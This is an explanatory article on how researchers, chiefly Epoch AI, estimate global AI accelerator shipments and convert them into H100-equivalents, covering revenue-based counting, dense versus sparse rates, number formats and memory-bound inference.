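# Estimates of global AI chip shipments and the H100-equivalent unit

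## What is counted, and why it must be estimated

Researchers estimate global AI chip shipments to work out how many AI chips exist and their total computing power. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. There is no public register of these chips, so researchers infer the number from company revenue, chip prices, production costs and occasional statements by the makers. They then convert the different chips into one unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is roughly the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

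The fullest public count is the AI Chip Sales dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (20 May 2026) gives its most recent written-up world total, about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The total is larger now, since Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

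### The chips and who makes them

Nearly all the chips counted are Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium, AMD Instinct, Huawei Ascend or Cambricon Siyuan chips. Most of these firms design chips and pay another company to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Cambricon's chips. Huawei has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls cut its access to TSMC. Some firms also share the design work. Google sets the overall architecture of a TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders production from TSMC and sells the chips to Google. Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house designer, Annapurna Labs.

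An accelerator starts as one or more dies, each a single piece of silicon. TSMC joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive memory that sits close to the processor. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is called CoWoS. Most people call the finished package "a chip".

Chipmakers rate a chip by its theoretical peak operations per second, written as FLOP/s for floating-point numbers and OP/s for integers. The rating depends on how many bits the number format uses to store each number, which is 16 in FP16 and 8 in FP8 or INT8. Halving the bits usually doubles the rate. The H100-equivalent (H100e) unit compares chips at 8 bits.

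The number of chips shipped is a poor guide to computing power because chips differ so much in performance. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table, one B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is worth about 2.5 H100e, while one H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, is worth about 0.15. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the number of chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million, about the same as the total in H100e, so the average chip was worth about one H100. The two totals matched only because powerful Blackwell chips happened to offset millions of weaker ones, and there is no reason to expect this to last.

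### Six things that people call shipments

Analysts and journalists use "shipments" for at least six quantities: dies made, packages finished, chips sold, chips delivered, chips installed and chips running. These counts can differ by millions on the same date.

The simplest confusion is between dies and packages. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs, excluding China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so the figure corresponds to 3 million chips by the usual count.

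Analysts count packages when they work from TSMC's packaging capacity, as Morgan Stanley did in forecasting Amazon's output. This count rises before sales do, because finished packages still have to go into servers and reach a customer. Stock can also build up, as at Cambricon, which made 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436.

Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around them, so it may book the revenue before any cloud company has received a machine. Epoch AI aims to count chips once they have reached the customer that will operate them and are "delivered and ready for installation or use", whether or not they are already online.

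Installed chips are in a data centre's racks, and running chips are also powered and in use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this delay to weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia booking a sale and OpenAI using the chips.

These lags make a large difference because the market is growing quickly. About a fifth of all the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold in that year's last quarter. Of the 20 million sold in total, Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to come online, and about 12 million if they take two. Retirements reduce the number running further, but retired chips stay in the cumulative count. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that the hardware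 generally lasts several years and most of the stock is recent.

The evidence for each maker comes from a slightly different stage between production and operation. The Nvidia and AMD counts start from revenue, so they are closer to counts of chips sold. The TPU count covers chips that Broadcom has produced for Google. The Huawei figures combine outside estimates of production and shipments. Amazon described its Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or operating. The world total adds all of these together.

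### What companies publish

None of the large designers regularly publishes unit sales by chip model. Their other disclosures vary a good deal and largely determine the method used to estimate shipments.

| Designer | What is public | What is not | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly data centre revenue, split into compute and networking; remarks on the product mix; one-off totals for two chip generations | Regular unit counts, average prices | Revenue divided by price |
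| AMD | Data centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors; a statement that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024 | AI chip revenue in most quarters, units | Revenue divided by price |
| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue, which includes networking gear and other customers' chips | TPU volumes, prices, Google's share | Cost plus margin |
| Amazon | A statement of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips (February 2026) | Quarterly Trainium revenue, volumes of other models | Disclosed number |
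| Huawei | Little that bears on unit sales | Units, prices | Outside analysts' estimates |
| Cambricon | Units made and sold each year, all products together; revenue by segment | Units by model | Disclosed number, adjusted |

The evidence can be indirect, as it is for the Google row. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. To estimate Broadcom's revenue from TPUs, an estimator has to subtract sales of networking products and of accelerators for customers other than Google.

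A smaller problem is that chipmakers' reporting periods don't match calendar quarters. Nvidia's quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and Broadcom's run about two months ahead of the calendar. Epoch AI assumes that sales are constant within each reporting period and divides them among calendar quarters by date. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia sold 600,000 chips from May to July and 900,000 from August to October. The estimate for July to September is then a third of the first figure plus two thirds of the second, or 800,000 chips. If sales were climbing throughout, this method would undercount July and overcount August and September, so the errors would partly cancel.

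Some patterns in the quarterly table come from the estimation method rather than from actual sales. The January 2026 table in Epoch AI's dataset lists about 541,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 and only 180,000 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is low because Nvidia's published accounts stopped at 26 October, and the table marks that quarter as incomplete. The table lists exactly 100,000 of Huawei's 910B chips in every quarter of 2024 because the source estimates were annual.

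Revenue data also arrive late. As Epoch AI noted, Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of October 2026, but its latest accounts, for the quarter ending in July, contained no Rubin sales. A count based on those accounts therefore omits Rubin chips.

### Three routes to a count

Where a company reports revenue and buyers' prices leak out, the estimator divides one by the other. This is how Epoch AI counts Nvidia's and AMD's chips:

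units = revenue from AI chips × share of that revenue from one model ÷ average price of that model

Suppose a company reports $10 billion of chip revenue for a quarter and indicates that 70% came from B200s and 30% from H100s. The prices and conversion rates below come from Epoch AI's January 2026 table, where a B200 costs $37,000 and an H100 $25,000.

- B200: $7 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 189,000 chips; at 2.53 H100e each, about 479,000 H100e.
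- H100: $3 billion ÷ $25,000 = 120,000 chips, or 120,000 H100e.
- Total: about 309,000 chips and 599,000 H100e.

The most obvious source of error is price. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 between $33,000 and $42,000, which gives a total of about 657,000 H100e at the low end and 542,000 at the high end. A subtler source is the product mix, where an error can move the chip count and the H100e total in opposite directions. If B200s had brought in 60% of the revenue and H100s 40%, the company would have sold about 13,000 more chips but 28,000 fewer H100e, because a dollar spent on B200s buys more computing power than a dollar spent on H100s.

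For Google's TPUs there is total spending to work from but no list price. Epoch AI builds a price from below, adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts (a bill of materials) and then allowing for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make and sells at a 60% margin has a price of $2,500. The number of chips is then spending divided by price, as before. The plausible range for Broadcom's margin is 50% to 65%, which puts the price of that same chip between $2,000 and about $2,860. The same spending would therefore buy 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at 65%.

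A disclosed number is the best evidence when it exists, but it still needs interpreting. Amazon published its figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips on 5 February 2026 without a date for the count, so treating it as the stock at the end of 2025 is a judgement. Cambricon's unit sales include small chips for devices outside data centres, which have to be excluded. A disclosure can also overturn a careful inference. Epoch AI had estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly from evidence about two large data centres, but cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon's statement.

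None of these methods fits Huawei, so Epoch AI's count for it combines other people's estimates, whose methods are mostly unpublished. For most figures in the dataset, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval (the range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value) is about twice the bottom. It is most confident in the Nvidia figures.

### Who wants the total

Forecasters want to know the total because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI development, and the number of chips limits how fast it can grow. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an analysis estimating that 40% of the growth in the computing power used to train models comes from using more chips. The total is also needed to calculate any company's share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 8.5% of all the computing power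 sold by then, but about 11% of what was running if chips take one quarter to come online and 14% if they take two. The difference affects estimates of how long the leading developers can keep expanding faster than the world's chip supply.

Governments mostly want to know where the chips are and who controls them. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. By then, it estimates, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

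Export licensing requires the most specific data. Under a US rule, it matters whether a sale to China would divert chips from American customers, but the rule gives no method for deciding this. IFP, a US think tank, proposed a method that assesses existing inventories and production capacity separately. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks of Nvidia's H200 to China at current prices would divert supply. Judging this requires counts of each chip model, both in inventory and sold, which a single world total in H100e does not provide.

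## How the H100-equivalent is defined and calculated

To convert a batch of chips into H100e, an estimator multiplies the number of chips by the speed of one of them and divides by the speed of an H100:

H100e = number of chips × chip's peak dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

The dense rate is the rate when the chip carries out every multiplication, including multiplications by zero.

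Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so one A100 is worth 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.3153 H100e. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s in the first quarter of 2022. Multiplying by 0.3153 gives about 46,550 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's published figure of 46,554.

Most of the specifications behind the ratios come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators. The ratio for a given model stays the same from quarter to quarter, so a wrong specification shifts every quarter's total for that model by the same proportion.

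Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a reference chip because people find one easier to picture than a raw rate. For example, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 had a combined peak of about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. The choice of reference chip does not affect comparisons between companies or years, since using the B200 instead would make every count smaller by the same factor of about 2.5. However, comparisons do depend on the choice of 8 bits, because some chips gain more than others from smaller number formats.

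### Where the figure of 1,979 comes from

An H100 has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply small matrices. In each clock cycle, a tensor core can do 512 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers, which count as 1,024 operations. The chip runs at about 1.83 billion cycles per second, so its peak 16-bit rate is 528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion, or about 989 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits the rate doubles to 1,979 trillion.

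Nvidia advertises higher rates of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. These assume structured sparsity, in which two of every four values in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Epoch AI divides by the dense 8-bit rate, which equals the sparse 16-bit rate, so that number appears on Nvidia's product page only as a 16-bit figure.

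Dividing by 3,958 instead would halve the H100e figure for any chip with a dense rating. Google's TPU v7, at about 4,612 trillion operations per second, would fall from 2.33 H100e to 1.17.

Dense rates make a fairer comparison for two reasons. A model benefits from structured sparsity only if its developer has arranged the zeros in the pattern the chip expects, and some chip designs cannot easily skip zeros. TPUs, for example, do their matrix arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units through which numbers move on a fixed schedule. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that skipping values would either stall the grid or require extra circuitry to rebuild the full stream of numbers. Amazon did build support for structured sparsity into Trainium2 and Trainium3.

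Halving a chip's sparse rate does not always give its dense rate. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 B300 chips at 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1,080 quadrillion without, so sparsity adds only a third. Halving the sparse figure would give 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip, but the dense rate is 15,000 trillion.

Press tables sometimes mix dense and sparse rates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit rates of 4,500 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 10,000 trillion for the B300. The B200 figure is dense and the B300 figure is sparse, so the newer chip looks more than twice as fast, although the two are equally fast at 8 bits.

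### Conversion ratios for the main chips

The table applies the formula to the chips that make up most of the world total and to several newer ones. Rates are in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | 8-bit rate | H100e per chip | How the rate is obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 | Published integer (INT8) rate |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 (rate × bits) ÷ 8 |
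| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3,958 with sparsity ÷ 2 |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | 5,000 | 2.53 | Rack's 720,000 with sparsity ÷ 72 chips ÷ 2 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.84 | Published dense rate |
| Google TPU v5e | 393 | 0.20 | Worked back from Epoch AI's ratio |
| Google TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 | 16-bit rate of 918 × 2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,612 | 2.33 | Pod's 42.5 million ÷ 9,216 chips |
| Google TPU 8t | 6,300 | 3.18 | 4-bit rate of 12,600 ÷ 2 |
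| Google TPU 8i | 5,050 or 10,100 | 2.6 or 5.1 | Sources conflict |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 or 1,334 | 0.66 or 0.67 | Published 8-bit rate, or 16-bit rate × 2 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 1.27 | Published 8-bit rate |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 1.32 | Worked back from Epoch AI's ratio |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560 to 800 | 0.28 to 0.40 | 16-bit rate of 280 to 400 × 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,530 | 0.77 | Worked back from Epoch AI's ratio |
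| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | Press report of the integer rate |

For the three chips marked "worked back", the rate is Epoch AI's H100e divided by its chip count and multiplied by 1,979. Those rows therefore show Epoch AI's assumptions and are not an independent check on them. Google Cloud's published specifications support Epoch AI's ratio for the TPU v6e. They list a 16-bit rate of 918 trillion operations per second, and doubling that and dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.93.

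The ratio for the B200 and B300 is based on the chips' speed in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the rack specification for all of these chips because most buyers choose racks. Standalone B200s run about 10% slower, at roughly 4,500 trillion operations per second, or 2.27 H100e. Applying the rack ratio to a million standalone B200s would therefore overstate their total by about 250,000 H100e.

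### Why 8 bits, and what changes at 16 or 4

Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that developers now widely use them to run models and that the leading laboratories also use them in training. Smaller formats use less memory and computation but are less precise. The choice of format makes little difference to the ratio for most chips.

Total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules, multiplies a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits, a difference due to rounding. If every chip's 8-bit rate were twice its 16-bit rate, as the H100's is, the 8-bit rate, the 16-bit rate and TPP would all give the same ratios between chips.

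The next table shows each chip's dense rate divided by the H100's rate at the same number of bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the last column uses a hypothetical H100 rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its 8-bit rate.

| Chip | Rate at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (trillions) | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
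| B300 | 2,500 / 5,000 / 15,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Rubin | 4,000 / 17,500 / 35,000 | 4.04 | 8.84 | 8.84 |
| TPU v6e | 918 / 1,836 / not published | 0.93 | 0.93 | – |
| Trainium2 | 667 / 1,299 / none | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Trainium3 | 671 / 2,517 / 2,517 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 0.64 |

Using each chip's best TPP gives the highest ratio in its row. The B200 has the same H100-equivalent value under every measure, according to Nvidia's specifications for its rack.

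*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the B300's gain over the B200 to faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory, with no change at 8 or 16 bits. The B300's H100e count therefore depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists about 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025, which equal 1.37 million H100e at 8 bits and 2.05 million by best TPP.

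Nvidia rates Rubin at 4.4 times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, where the usual factor is two, presumably because it devoted more of the chip's circuitry to small formats. A data centre that Nvidia is planning in Japan, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, would have about 243,000 H100e by the 8-bit measure but only 111,000 by the 16-bit measure. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, the measured growth of the world total will therefore depend more on the number format than it did in 2024 or 2025.

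AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists the same processing rate for Trainium3 at 4 bits as at 8. The chip is about twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8 bits but no faster at 16.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 computing clusters, measures performance in 16-bit operations. It projects that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² of them per second, equivalent to about 20 million H100s. That equals 20 million H100e under the 8-bit formula only if the chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A machine that reached the same 16-bit rate with Rubin chips would need 5 million of them, or about 44 million H100e by the 8-bit formula.

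TPP is a convenient threshold for deciding which chips to count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a published scenario of rapid AI progress, considers only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a minimum TPP for their die size. This includes the A100 (4,992) but excludes the H20 (2,368) and the TPU v5e (about 3,100). Epoch AI has no such cut-off and counts each of the excluded chips as a fraction of an H100. The difference affects comparisons of the two totals, because Epoch AI's January 2026 table includes about 2.3 million v5e chips made by the end of 2024, counted as about 450,000 H100e.

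The H100 has no 4-bit rate to use as the baseline for a 4-bit measure. The assumed rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second is consistent with TPP, but a real H100 would have to process 4-bit numbers with its 8-bit circuits, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. With that baseline, the B300 would be worth 7.6 H100s instead of 3.8, and every other chip's 4-bit ratio would also double.

Waiting to switch to the 4-bit rate also makes practical sense, because new number formats took three to four years to become widespread in past cycles, according to Epoch AI. The B200, which has a 4-bit mode, started shipping in late 2024, so the same pace would put wide adoption in 2027 or 2028. Even then, some work will need more precision. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip industry conference, notes that not all functions can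 run at 4 bits on Google's new training chip. For now the 8-bit rate is the better choice, though it undervalues the B300 for customers who already run models at 4 bits.

### Chips with missing or conflicting specifications

Epoch AI generally uses each chip's highest 8-bit rating, whether FP8 or INT8. INT8 numbers are whole numbers from a short, evenly spaced range, while FP8 numbers use some of their bits to set the scale and can represent both very small and very large values. This wider range matters more for training than for running a finished model.

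The A100 lacks the FP8 mode that Nvidia introduced with the H100, so Epoch AI uses the chip's INT8 rate of 624 trillion operations per second. This probably overstates the A100's training performance, because a developer who trains at 8 bits on an H100 would have to use 16 bits on an A100, which halves the rate to 312 trillion. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives a ratio of 0.16, half of Epoch AI's figure.

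Applying INT8 to every chip would cause a much worse error. Nvidia cut the B300's INT8 rate to about 330 trillion operations per second to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic, so a strict INT8 count would value it at 0.17 H100e, less than a TPU v5e. Epoch AI avoids this by using each chip's fastest 8-bit format.

The rule works in the other direction for Amazon's first Trainium chip. AWS gives it an FP8 rate of 191 trillion operations per second, or about 0.10 H100e. Epoch AI's January 2026 table groups Trainium1 with Inferentia, an older Amazon line for running models, and counts each chip as 0.19 H100e, which implies a rate of about 380 trillion. An INT8 rate twice as high as the FP8 rate would explain the gap. The table assigns 250,000 of these chips to each of the first three quarters of 2024, which is about 24,000 H100e per quarter at the lower rate and 48,000 at the higher one.

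The gap for Trainium2 is much smaller. Epoch AI's ratio of 0.674 corresponds to doubling the 16-bit rate of 667 trillion operations per second, whereas AWS's own FP8 rate gives 0.656. Across Amazon's 1.4 million chips, the difference is about 25,000 H100e. A copying error can cause a much larger discrepancy. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists Trainium2's FP8 rate as 1,299 in a row measured in quadrillions, but AWS's figure is in trillions.

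Sources for Google's TPU 8i imply 8-bit rates that differ by a factor of two. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give peak 4-bit rates of 12,600 trillion operations per second for the 8t and 10,100 trillion for the 8i. They write that the 8t's 4-bit mode doubles the throughput of its matrix unit, so its 8-bit rate should be about 6,300 trillion. If the same is true of the 8i, its 8-bit rate should be about 5,050 trillion. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives an 8-bit rate of 11.6 million trillion for a pod of 1,152 8i chips, or about 10,100 trillion per chip.

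Both reports would be right if the 8i, like Trainium3, ran 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Each 8i would then be worth 5.1 H100e. This explanation fits heise online's remark that Google concentrated on FP8 and INT8 for this chip, and Gupta and Mugazambi list native 4-bit arithmetic as a feature only of the 8t. But at the conference ServeTheHome covered, Google's speakers said the 8i has more memory for each unit of computing. If it reaches 10,100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, however, it has about 18% less memory bandwidth per 8-bit operation than the 8t. So 2.6 H100e remains possible, and estimates should include both figures until Google publishes an explicit 8-bit rate.

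Huawei's chips have several published ratings because they come in variants. The Ascend 910B is usually rated at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its variants range from 280 to 400 trillion. These rates double at 8 bits, giving 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip, with 0.32 for the usual rating. Epoch AI accounts for this range with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values from the plausible ranges of both specifications and chip counts and reporting the middle and spread of the results. Its January 2026 table gives about 0.35 H100e per chip. For the roughly 400,000 910Bs that Epoch AI counts in 2024, the total ranges from 113,000 to 162,000 H100e depending on the specifications alone.

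The 910C has no published INT8 rate. Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit rate, which sources put at 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. This is reasonable because the 910B's INT8 rate is twice its 16-bit rate, though the ratio doesn't hold for every chip, including Rubin and Trainium3.

Public evidence on Cambricon's Siyuan 590 conflicts too, and Epoch AI collected three incompatible figures:

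- An INT8 rate of 512 trillion gives 512 ÷ 1,979 = 0.26 H100e.
- A TPP of 4,493, from the brokerage Bernstein, gives 4,493 ÷ 15,832 = 0.28.
- A 16-bit rate of 345 trillion, which appears on a slide attributed to a Cambricon founder, gives 345 ÷ 989 = 0.35.

Epoch AI uses a ratio of 0.26 for the Cambricon chip, which agrees with press reports that it has about 80% of an A100's performance. The 16-bit figure would make it faster than an A100, which contradicts those reports. The uncertainty has little effect on the world total. Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 of these chips in 2025, so the totals from the lowest and highest ratios differ by only about 10,000 H100e.

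### Different chips with the same score

The figure of 1,979 trillion is for the H100 SXM, which plugs into a special server board. Nvidia also sells the H100 NVL, which fits a standard expansion slot. Its sparse 8-bit rate is 3,341 trillion and its dense rate is half that, so it equals 0.84 H100e. Epoch AI's revenue-based count does not separate the two versions and counts every H100 as 1 H100e.

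The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, so it also scores exactly 1, but it has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory against the H100's 80 GB. Epoch AI combines the two chips in one row because it lacks separate sales figures. This doesn't affect the H100e total, but it hides how much of that total came from H200s, and memory can determine how quickly a chip runs a large model.

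## Where equal H100-equivalents do unequal work

It is tempting to treat an H100e count as a measure of useful capacity, so that a company with two million H100e could train or run twice as much AI as a rival with one million. But a chip's useful output depends on more than its peak rate:

useful output = peak rate × fraction of the peak achieved ÷ operations needed per unit of output

An H100e count measures only peak computing speed. Equal counts therefore mean equal output only if arithmetic limits the work, the chips reach similar fractions of their peak, and their software is equally good. Well-tuned work commonly reaches 35 to 50% of peak and poorly tuned work as little as 10 to 20%, so the fraction can differ widely between chips.

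### Training, reading and writing

Large training runs come closest to meeting these conditions. During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens (word fragments) at once, so it uses each weight it loads from memory in thousands of multiplications. It therefore spends most of its time on arithmetic, and a higher peak rate shortens the job.

Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt and can process all its tokens in parallel. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, advises customers that computing is the bottleneck in this stage, as it is in image and video generation. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it fetches the weights again, along with the KV cache, its stored record of the conversation so far. Memory usually limits the speed of this stage.

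Even in training, H100e is only a rough guide. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the latest round of MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark suite, Nvidia's Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, which is a B300 paired with an Nvidia CPU. Rubin's H100e value is 3.5 times the B300's, but its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high. The speedup is closer to the 16-bit ratio, possibly because much of the training still used more than 8 bits.

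### Memory and the links between chips

The H100 and H200 have the same H100e value, but they can perform differently because the H200 has more memory. For example, a hypothetical model might have 70 billion weights, which fill 70 GB at 8 bits each, and store 50 kilobytes for every token of a conversation. A conversation of 262,000 tokens would then need about 13 GB. After loading the model, an H100 with 80 GB can't fit even one such conversation, while an H200 with 141 GB can fit five.

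Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, then limits how fast the H200 can answer. To add one token to each of the five conversations, the chip has to read the weights and all five stored records once, about 135 GB in total. At 4.8 TB per second this takes 28 milliseconds, so each user gets about 35 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take less than a millisecond at the peak rate, so a chip with ten times the H200's peak rate and the same memory would be hardly any faster.

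Peak computing performance has also grown faster than memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. H100e therefore tends to undervalue older chips for memory-bound work. For example, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e but has almost half of the H100's memory bandwidth.

The most extreme case is the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, which has 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.35. The January 2026 sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists about 960,000 H20s for 2024, equivalent to 144,000 H100e. Together those chips have as much memory bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s. An H100e count therefore probably understates how many long conversations China's chips can serve.

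The links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 TB of memory, so an operator has to split the model across servers and send data over slower connections. The model fits in one GB300 rack, where 72 chips share fast links and about 20 TB of memory.

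The links between chips can change a chip's output even when the model fits in one server. The venture capital firm Wing, in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), cites a SemiAnalysis test of B200s running the model DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack, though the peak computing rates of the two versions differ by only about 10%.

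Large training runs also depend on the links between chips, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* compares the largest clusters companies entered: 10,240 GB300s for Nvidia, 8,192 TPU v7s for Google and 128 MI355Xs for AMD. Hardwareluxx connects AMD's small entry to its lack of a rack-scale link, which AMD is adding in its next generation. An MI355X may be good value in a small job but do much less work than its H100e count in a very large one.

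### Software

Software can matter more than hardware specifications. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May. The 19-fold gain came from three changes to an open-source program that runs models, while the chip and its H100e value stayed the same.

The gains in training are smaller. Hardwareluxx reports that in the latest MLPerf round, software improved performance on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and between 20 and 85% for Nvidia. Assuming equally good software is therefore safer for training than for inference, though an 85% gain is still larger than many of the differences between rival chips.

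### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) combines several of these limits into a single figure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents it as a way to compare hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once. These agents are models that work through a long task in many steps and reread their earlier work at each step.

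Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context that the system has already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the result depends on a chip's arithmetic rate, its support for low-precision formats, its memory capacity and bandwidth, and how fast chips exchange data.

Epoch AI added version 1 of the index to its hardware database on 19 October 2026. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI models what a chip needs for prefill and decode, using four model architectures and speeds from 50 to 400 tokens per second per request. It weights the speeds logarithmically, so the ranges 50–100, 100–200 and 200–400 count equally. Scores are relative to a GB300, which scores 1. The changelog labels the speeds "SOL", presumably for "speed of light", an engineering term for the theoretical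 maximum performance of hardware.

On agentic inference, one GB300 scores as much as about eight H200s, compared with 2.5 by H100e. Multiplying each chip type's score by the number of those chips in existence, then adding the results, gives the world total for this workload.

Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic capacity of all chips sold to date grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The average H100e in the world's stock therefore provided about 77% more agentic capacity than a year earlier.

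Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak computing power. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47 percentage points of that agentic capacity, and the B200 and GB200 accounted for the other 26. By these shares, one H100e of Blackwell provided as much agentic capacity as 2.7 H100e of other chips. Google's TPU v7 provided about 14% of agentic capacity.

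Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next chip generation, Rubin, also brings a smaller gain. A Rubin chip is worth 2.2 GB300s on the index, but 3.5 when measured in H100e. With Rubin, H100e totals could therefore grow faster than agentic capacity, reversing the recent pattern.

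The 90% interval understates the real uncertainty because it reflects doubts about shipments and hardware mix but not about the model itself, which ignores how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput.

If every chip reached half its modelled throughput, comparisons between chips would not change, but a test of the GB300 alone can't show whether the shortfall is uniform. If the TPU v7 reached only a quarter of its modelled throughput while every other chip reached half, its share of agentic capacity would be 7.5% instead of 14%.

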